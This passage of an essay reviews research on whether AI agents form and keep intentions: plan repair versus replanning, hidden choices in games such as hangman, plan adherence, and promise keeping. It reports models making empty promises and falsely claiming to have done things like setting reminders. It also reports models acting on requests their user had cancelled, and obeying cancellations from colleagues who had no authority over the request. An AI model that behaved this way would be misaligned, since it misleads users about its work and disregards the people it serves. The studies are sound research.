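An agent that drops one intention may have to drop others that depend on it. Suppose the coding agent also intends to describe the countdown in the user manual. When it gives up the countdown, it should give up the manual entry too, even if the user's message didn't mention the manual.

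The database is coherent if the agent believes that it could carry out all its intentions together. Van Zee and colleagues use an example to show that this requirement is weak. Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, but has enough money for only one. Bobby's intentions are still coherent if it could rob a bank in between. An agent therefore also needs limits on what it may do to keep its plans possible.

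### The cost of checking

An agent can apply these rules only to changes it has noticed, but looking for changes and working out how to respond both take time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation. Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plans only when doing so would change them, but it often can't know that without reconsidering.

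Researchers built a simulation called Tileworld to study this problem. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by filling holes, which appear and disappear unpredictably. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) proposes that the best way for an agent to divide its time between thinking and acting depends largely on its environment, so the simulation lets experimenters vary both the agent and the world.

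Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold and cautious agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where agents score points by reaching holes before they disappear. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and planning took time, because cautious ones kept stopping to confirm plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had opened. Reducing the time needed for planning also favoured caution, since reconsidering then delayed the agent less.

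Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 30, so if the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent fills it. But if the hole disappears after the third move, the bold agent still makes the remaining seven. If planning takes no time, both agents arrive after 10 units, and the cautious agent can change course before any move.

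We can make the same comparison for the coding agent. Suppose it is about to start a new stage of work. If something has already spoiled its plan, the work will be wasted, at a cost of 5. For a cost of 1, the agent can read its messages and rerun the tests, which will reveal any problem in time. If p is the chance that the plan is spoiled, checking pays when:

p × 5 > 1, so p > 20%

If the check detects only 80% of problems, the agent should check only when p exceeds 25%, because 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 = 1. A less reliable check is a reason to check less often, unless the agent can make the check more reliable or easier to run.

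How soon p reaches 20% depends on how fast things change. If each step has a 2% chance of spoiling the plan, the chance that something has gone wrong since the last check is 19.9% after 11 steps and 21.5% after 12. If each step has a 10% chance, the total passes 20% after three steps. An agent working alone on old code can therefore go longer between checks than one sharing files with a hundred copies of itself.

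### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

Once an agent finds that its plan no longer works, it can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, compares the values of these choices:

value of repairing = V − loss of quality − cost of repair − σ × steps changed

value of replanning = V − cost of a new plan − σ × steps changed

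value of abandoning = W

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and W is the value of abandoning the goal, for example by handing the task to a person. The penalty σ represents the trouble each changed step causes anyone relying on the old plan, such as a manager who approved it or another agent whose work has to fit with it.

The disadvantages of repair grow with the depth of the damage, which Tewari defines as the share of remaining steps that are broken or depend on a broken step. The disadvantages of making a new plan don't depend on depth. So there is usually a threshold below which the agent should repair the plan, and above which it should replan or abandon the goal, whichever is better. If σ is high enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

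With one set of Tewari's illustrative parameters, 30 steps remain, abandoning is worth 30 and each changed step costs 0.25:

| | Repair when 50% is affected | Repair when 80% is affected | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best plan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Loss of quality | 2.83 | 5.72 | 0 |
| Cost of repairing or planning | 2.61 | 4.59 | 3 |
| Cost of changed steps | 0.94 | 1.50 | 6 |
| Result | 33.62 | 28.19 | 31 |

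The agent should repair the plan when less than about 65% of it is affected and replan when more is, so it should repair at 50% and replan at 80%. If there were no penalty for changing steps, a new plan would be worth 37 and the threshold would fall to about 32%. If the penalty were 0.5 per changed step, a new plan would be worth only 25, which is less than abandoning, so the agent would repair damage up to about 64% and give up beyond that.

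A plan's structure affects how much of it a single break damages. If each of the 30 steps depends on the one before, a break at a random point affects 15.5 steps on average, or about 52% of the plan. If the steps form three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5 steps, or about 18%. When changes carry no penalty, the agent should make a new plan in the first case and repair the existing one in the second.

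These calculations exclude work already done, except where it makes the rest of the task easier or improves the result. An agent following Tewari's rule may keep an old plan that is worse than a new one would be, because the losses from switching would outweigh the gains. Its commitment is a preference that takes those losses into account, so it never acts against its present ranking of the options, whereas a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense might.

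This matters for language models because they can write a new plan with very little effort. Tewari shows that as the effort of planning falls to zero, an agent with no penalty for changing its plan should replan after even the slightest damage, provided that repair still takes some effort or leaves a worse plan. The only remaining reason to keep a damaged plan is that others rely on it. Bratman's point about lack of time would matter much less for an agent that could think through all its options almost instantly, but the ten copies editing a program would still need to agree on how to count days.

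When disruptions keep happening, the agent may do best to continue with a slightly damaged plan and revise it only when the damage passes a certain level. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan harder to work with, much as repeated quick fixes make software harder to work with. If this burden eventually outweighs the extra effort of replanning, the agent should make a new plan.

Measuring the damage is useful only if the result could change the decision. If the threshold is 65% and the agent already knows that the damage is between 10% and 30%, it should repair the plan without measuring further. If the damage could be either 20% or 90%, measuring it may be worth the effort.

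Tewari checked the theory by computer and found no errors in its results, but didn't test it on working agents. The main evidence comes from a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which travel-planning agents had to revise itineraries after disruptions. Methods that repaired the itinerary preserved 86–92% of it, compared with 57–65% for replanning. Repairing the itinerary part by part was at least as successful as replanning, except when the strongest planner faced several disruptions. This pattern fits the theory, but Tewari didn't use the benchmark to estimate any of the model's quantities, so the comparison isn't a precise test.

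### When the user changes the request

A plan can also stop making sense because the user wants something different. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, examines which finished parts of a task an agent should then keep, patch or discard. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels and filtered the results by location and then by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews as well, all three steps are still useful. If she no longer cares about luxury, the agent should drop the rating filter and rank the wider list instead. If she would rather stay near the airport, it has to redo both filters.

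In the airport case, the agent applied the rating filter to hotels in the wrong place. An agent that considers each result separately can easily miss this, because the user hasn't changed her mind about ratings and so the filter looks unaffected.

Chowdhury proves that a fixed rule based only on whether a change affects a step's own requirement cannot both avoid outdated results and save as much work as possible. Two steps can look identical by that standard even though only one used an outdated result. The rule has to treat them the same way, so it either keeps both and reuses something invalid or redoes both and wastes work. To do better, the agent has to take into account what each step depended on.

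Chowdhury therefore divides the job between a language model and ordinary code. The model identifies what kind of change the user has made, and the code works out which results that change affects. In 188 artificial cases, this method achieved all the possible savings with each of three models. When the models judged every step separately, they achieved 28%, 4% and 0% of the possible savings.

On CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks, a program that correctly identified which results to keep reduced the average cost by 43% compared with starting over. Keeping every result gave a correct answer only 67% of the time. When GPT-4o had to identify the kind of change from less explicit wording, the method achieved 90% of the possible savings.

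These results depend on an accurate record of what each step used, and the requests were artificial. Discarding a result also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

Another experiment, with GPT-5, suggests that keeping the full message history can make it harder for an agent to adapt to a change. When the agent kept its finished work and its full message history after a change, it passed 11% of tasks, the same as when it started over. When it kept the work but received only a summary of what was done and what remained, it passed 52%. Perhaps the old messages led it to keep returning to the original request, although the shorter context may have helped for other reasons.

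In the countdown case, an agent that decides to stop must therefore also decide which work to keep. It should discard the unfinished display and the plan for a manual entry, but the corrected date function is still useful if other parts of the program rely on it.

### What language agents lack

Codex's planning tool can keep a list of steps in the context, but a BDI design needs more than that. Fan and Lan (*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, 2026) compare ten older designs for intelligent agents with eight general software frameworks for language agents and 42 more specialised modern systems. They argue that passing a task to another agent, or recording it in a task field, doesn't create a commitment. The software also has to record why the commitment is still in force and what would justify continuing, delegating, suspending or abandoning it.

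Some research systems already represent beliefs and intentions explicitly, check plans before acting, or detect when an agent has departed from the user's request. But Fan and Lan found none that combined all the necessary rules in a form developers could readily use elsewhere. Their search wasn't exhaustive and their classifications are provisional, so other systems may come closer.

Suspension is an especially clear gap, and Rao and Georgeff's three policies don't cover it either. If the user says that customers are still deciding about the countdown, the agent should stop building it but remember it. A useful record would include that the user requested the countdown, that it depends on the date function, that work is paused until the customers decide, and that the agent should drop it if they say no. The record would have to remain available after the harness shortens the context, and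 something would have to make the agent check it when the answer arrived.

The harness could do some of this with ordinary code. It could store the record, check for the customers' answer and block further work on the display until it arrives. It could also log how much computation planning takes and which steps have failed, though someone would still have to decide how large the penalty for changing a plan should be. The commitment might then belong to the whole system rather than to the model, because the model could abandon the plan as soon as someone ran it without the harness.

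## Do language models keep their commitments?

A coding agent that promises to update the user manual but never does may have written a sentence that suited the conversation without deciding to make the update. It may instead have formed the intention and then lost it, perhaps because the harness shortened the context. Or it may have dropped the intention for a good reason, such as the user deciding to delete the manual. The agent leaves the manual unchanged in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to control whether the agent makes a choice, whether a record of that choice survives, and whether anything happens that would justify abandoning it.

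### A word that nobody wrote down

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues used this game to support their view that language models play roles. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but its context then contains only that claim, not an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen a teapot would say "teapot" both times. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had never chosen an object, and that its answers only narrowed the range of objects it could still name.

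The argument depends on generating the reply again, because consistent answers in a single game don't show that the model picked a word. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) describes a version of the game in which the model picks a secret word from a fixed list and loses as soon as its answers contradict one another. A model could win without picking a word, by making sure that at least one word on the list still fits all its answers.

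Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a hidden choice without asking the model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model thinks of 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40%, its rate of "yes" answers should be 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3 and 0 for every other number. The ten rates should add up to 1 whichever numbers the model favours.

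For seven of the models, the total was 0 because they never said "yes". An August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when there were 20. Even a total of 1 would be weak evidence of commitment, because a model that picked a new number at random for each answer would also average 1.

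Huang and colleagues also had two models play a long version of twenty questions, with up to 250 comparisons such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, and GPT-4o mini in none. When the researchers told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still avoided contradictions in only 21% of games, or 27.5% if they also gave it the correct order of objects by size, weight and so on. The researchers mainly blame the lack of a stable hidden choice of object, but these results suggest that most of GPT-4o's contradictions probably had another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

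### What happens when the reasoning survives

A model that reasons before it replies may choose a word in its reasoning and then lose it, because standard chat services delete the reasoning between turns. *There is no one there* compares this model to someone who wakes up with no memory of yesterday and reads in a transcript that she had thought of a number. She can't say which number, but that doesn't show she never chose one.

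Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, found a way to distinguish the two possibilities. They had four open models host hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and shows where each guessed letter occurs in it. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. There were five candidates, including the revealed word, and all of them fitted the game so far. To pass, a model had to say "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four.

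The models passed in 2 to 12% of games when the researchers deleted their reasoning after every turn, and in 82 to 98% when the reasoning stayed in the context. Nothing else differed, and nothing in the game gave the models a reason to change their word, so they must usually have chosen one and then lost it when the reasoning was deleted. Baldelli and colleagues saw the same thing in an ordinary chat with Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to the summary of its reasoning, Gemini chose GALAXY on the first turn. On the next turn, it reasoned from the word JUNGLE and told the player that the word contained no A. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning before it claimed to have a word, so it may never have chosen one.

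With four existing memory systems, the models passed in at most 14% of hangman games, because the systems stored the rules and the player's guesses but not the secret word. A short private notebook worked much better. When the harness had the models rewrite their notes every turn, they passed in 76 to 100% of games, typically with fewer than 100 tokens of notes. When the models could decide whether to rewrite their notes, they passed in 12 to 78%. The models could mostly keep to a word they could see, but they didn't always save it.

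Notes helped less in another game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis. Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of the time, whatever memory it had. One likely reason is that it tended to name the illness during the conversation, which means it failed to keep the illness secret, not that it switched to a different one.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

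A network can also settle on a word without writing it down, at least for one line of verse. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model produces one token at a time, so it might have written most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

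The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

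These interventions changed the line the model wrote, which makes them stronger evidence than using a probe to find the word in the model's activity. They also show something like the means-end reasoning that Bratman associated with intention, because the model wrote earlier words that led up to "green" rather than just attaching it to the line it would have written anyway.

The rhyme is less like an intention in other respects. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, so the model seems to have had a shortlist rather than a settled choice, which is closer to Holton's partial intentions. The interventions also don't show whether the model would resist reconsidering. As with the choice between clear and fast code, researchers could make the rejected word slightly more attractive and see whether the model switched. If it usually kept its first choice, we would have better grounds for calling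 that choice a small intention, though one lasting only a few words.

The rhyme result is also relevant to hangman. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that no agent relying only on the visible conversation can keep its word secret and also answer consistently with one fixed word. Suppose that "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the game so far and the player guesses Z. The agent should say no if its word is "planet" and yes if it is "puzzle", but it sees the same text in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

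This argument assumes that the same text is compatible with either word. An agent that always chose "planet" when asked to play would answer consistently, and a player who didn't know its habit would still have to guess. A network could also work out a word from the opening of the game, as Claude works out a rhyme from the first line, and get the same word each time it processed that text. The low scores show that the models rarely do this, but they don't rule out that the models can.

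### Plans that agents declare

An agent that writes down a plan can't lose it the way a chatbot loses its hangman word, as long as the plan stays in the context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B write plans for simulated household chores, software repairs and two sets of web tasks. Each model then carried out its task one action at a time. Its plan stayed in the context, but the harness didn't force it to follow the plan. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent completed every checkable step in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

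The agents kept 42 to 68% of their plans on one set of web tasks and 12 to 45% on the other three sets of tasks. (The paper's abstract gives the lower range as 22 to 45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repairs.) They kept a smaller share of longer plans. On the household tasks, Gemma kept 50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because one missed step makes the whole plan fail, but if Gemma had the same independent chance of keeping each step, it would have kept about 36% of the longer plans.

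These figures don't measure how often the agents were right to depart from their plans. Suppose an agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard and then on the shelf, but sees it on the table as soon as it enters the kitchen. It has no reason to open the cupboard, yet the program would count the plan as broken. Deciding whether an agent has kept its plan is also hard for people. Two people judged 100 household runs, and their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about equally well.

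Oota and colleagues also ran the models in harnesses that enforced plans, and the results provide some indirect evidence. One harness carried out the original plan without changes, while another let the model revise the remaining steps as it went along. The success rates on the household tasks were:

| Model | Plan in the context only | Fixed plan enforced | Revisable plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
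| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 15% | 52% | 55% |

All three models did best when they could revise their plans, so some changes were probably improvements. But agents with the plan only in their context were just as free to change course, and they did no better than agents with a fixed plan (with Gemma, far worse). So it seems unlikely that the models had good reasons for breaking most of the plans they abandoned. The comparison is only suggestive, because the harnesses differed in other ways too, and Qwen and Gemma did better on software repairs with a fixed plan than with a revisable one.

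A more direct test would make a planned step pointless in half of the runs. For instance, if the agent plans to look for a mug in the cupboard, the mug could be placed where the agent will see it earlier. An agent that drops steps for good reasons would skip the cupboard only in those runs, while one that has lost track of its plan would skip it about as often in the other runs.

More memory is unlikely to help much, because the agent already has the plan in front of it. The enforcing harnesses instead take some control away from the model.

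### Promises that no one can keep

An agent can also make a promise it cannot keep. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't send a reminder tomorrow, even if it says it will. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for promises of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

Researchers gave four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay rent or to remember an allergy for next time. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of all replies, the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something that it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. In most of the other replies, the model said that it couldn't help or told the user how to get the result another way.

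The exact rate is uncertain. A language model labelled the replies, and people who checked a sample thought it had found too many failures. Correcting for this could lower the rate to 31.5%. In addition, about half of the requests were templates written by the researchers. Requests based on real voice commands produced failures in 26% of replies.

In these cases, the promise was already empty when the model made it. Nothing happened afterwards that could have made the agent lose its commitment or given it a good reason to drop it. The model may have had a false belief about what it could do. There is some evidence for this, because the failure rate fell to 25.0% when the researchers added a paragraph saying that the model ran only when the user sent a message and couldn't act afterwards. The remaining failures are harder to excuse. If a person promises to call tomorrow just after hearing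 that she will have no phone, we assume that she is insincere or isn't thinking about what she is saying, and in either case she doesn't intend to call.

Models don't always use the tools they have for keeping their promises. When they had a tool for scheduling reminders, 14.8% of replies still failed. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, models scheduled nothing for 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduled action. Without a scheduled reminder, the promise remains in the transcript, but the agent won't run at the right time to read it and act.

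Tang and colleagues compared three remedies for agents that had the scheduling tool. Adding the paragraph about how the model ran made no difference. An explicit instruction to schedule the action or decline reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points, but it also increased refusals of requests the models could have fulfilled by 8.8 points. Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones reduced failures by 12.5 points and increased refusals by only 0.8 points. However, rewriting a reply only withdraws the promise, so the user still doesn't get a reminder.

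GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It usually avoided failing by saying that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also labelled the replies, including its own, so this figure needs independent confirmation. If the figure is roughly right, empty promises are largely a weakness of smaller models.

### Forgotten or released?

A promise differs from a private plan because the person who receives it can release the one who made it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), Wei, Shen and colleagues use this difference to tell promises that an agent forgets from ones that it rightly drops. In a typical scenario, Alice asks her team's shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. After some unrelated messages, Alice cancels the request, a colleague with no authority over it tries to cancel it, or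 nobody tries. The assistant then receives a message that the agenda is final, and the researchers check whether it books the room.

They ran such scenarios with six models, first without giving them any policy on who could cancel a request:

| Model | Dropped the promise when nobody had cancelled | Carried it out after the person who asked had cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% |
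| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-9B was one of the two most reliable models on the middle column alone, but it usually booked the room even after Alice had told it not to and it had acknowledged her message. Llama dropped the promise 64% of the time when nobody had cancelled and 61% of the time when Alice had, so the cancellation can't explain the drops. Llama seems to have forgotten its promises. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to dropping promises only when it should. Some of the drops in the middle column occurred because one type of request left out the text that the assistant was supposed to post, and several models replied with a request for it instead of posting.

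The larger models made a different mistake. When a colleague without authority told them directly not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. They remembered the promise but had no good reason to drop it. Both models largely stopped making this mistake when given an explicit policy that only the person who made a request, or someone she names, can cancel it.

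The policy didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out promises that Alice had released them from. Having the agent keep its own record of each promise stopped this in four of the five models tested. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both the policy and the record, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The record helped agents track whether a promise was still in force, but they also needed a rule about who could change that.

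The researchers wrote the assistant's promise themselves so that it would be the same in every run of the experiment. The results therefore show how a model treats a promise attributed to it in its context, but they don't show whether a model forms an intention when it makes a promise.

### Remembering at the right moment

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a system that separates storing an intention from deciding when to act on it. It keeps a list of pending intentions, each with its goal, any condition for acting and the messages that support it. When something new happens, a language model decides whether to act on an intention, wait, look for more information or drop it. The system removes a one-off intention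 from the list once the agent has carried it out.

They tested the system on PM-Bench, a simulation by Liu and Gabriel that covers seven days and 80 decisions. Some tasks become due at a certain time and others after a certain event. GPT-4o did 40% of its tasks on time without added memory and 59% with the new system. Its mistaken actions fell from about 24 to 6 per 100 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 43% to 70%, but its version of the system also learned from an evaluator's feedback at the end of each simulated day, so GPT-4o's result is a better measure of what the memory added.

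Ordinary memory systems sometimes made agents act too often. With one such system, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 60% of its tasks on time, up from 48%, but its mistaken actions rose from 58 to 84 per 100 decisions. In one example, an agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two memory systems retrieved the task when a related message arrived, and the agent proposed calling too early. With one of the two, it proposed the call again after someone had cancelled it. The new system waited, then dropped the task after the cancellation.

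Storing the intentions seems to have mattered less than keeping the messages that supported them. When Bei and colleagues deleted all pending intentions at every new event, the overall score fell by only about two points out of 100 for both Claude models. When they replaced the messages supporting each intention with the most recent ones, Haiku's score fell by more than eight points and its rate of mistaken actions more than doubled. Perhaps the agents could often recover what they had intended from other records, but needed the original request to judge whether it was time to act.

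A missed task in PM-Bench could still mean either that the agent had lost the intention or that it hadn't recognised the cue. To find out, researchers could copy the simulation at the moment of each missed action and ask the agent in the copy to list everything it still had to do. If the task appeared on the list, the agent had kept the intention but hadn't recognised the cue. They would ask in a copy because the question might remind the original agent to act.

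In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) proposes software that would bring up the question automatically. It stores messages to send later, as well as scheduled times to reconsider whether to say anything at all. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the system may prepare a message wishing her luck, but it has to check the latest conversation before sending it, in case the interview has been cancelled. The same design could remind the coding agent of the manual once the date test passes. If the agent still left the manual unchanged without a good reason, forgetting would no longer excuse its failure to keep the promise.
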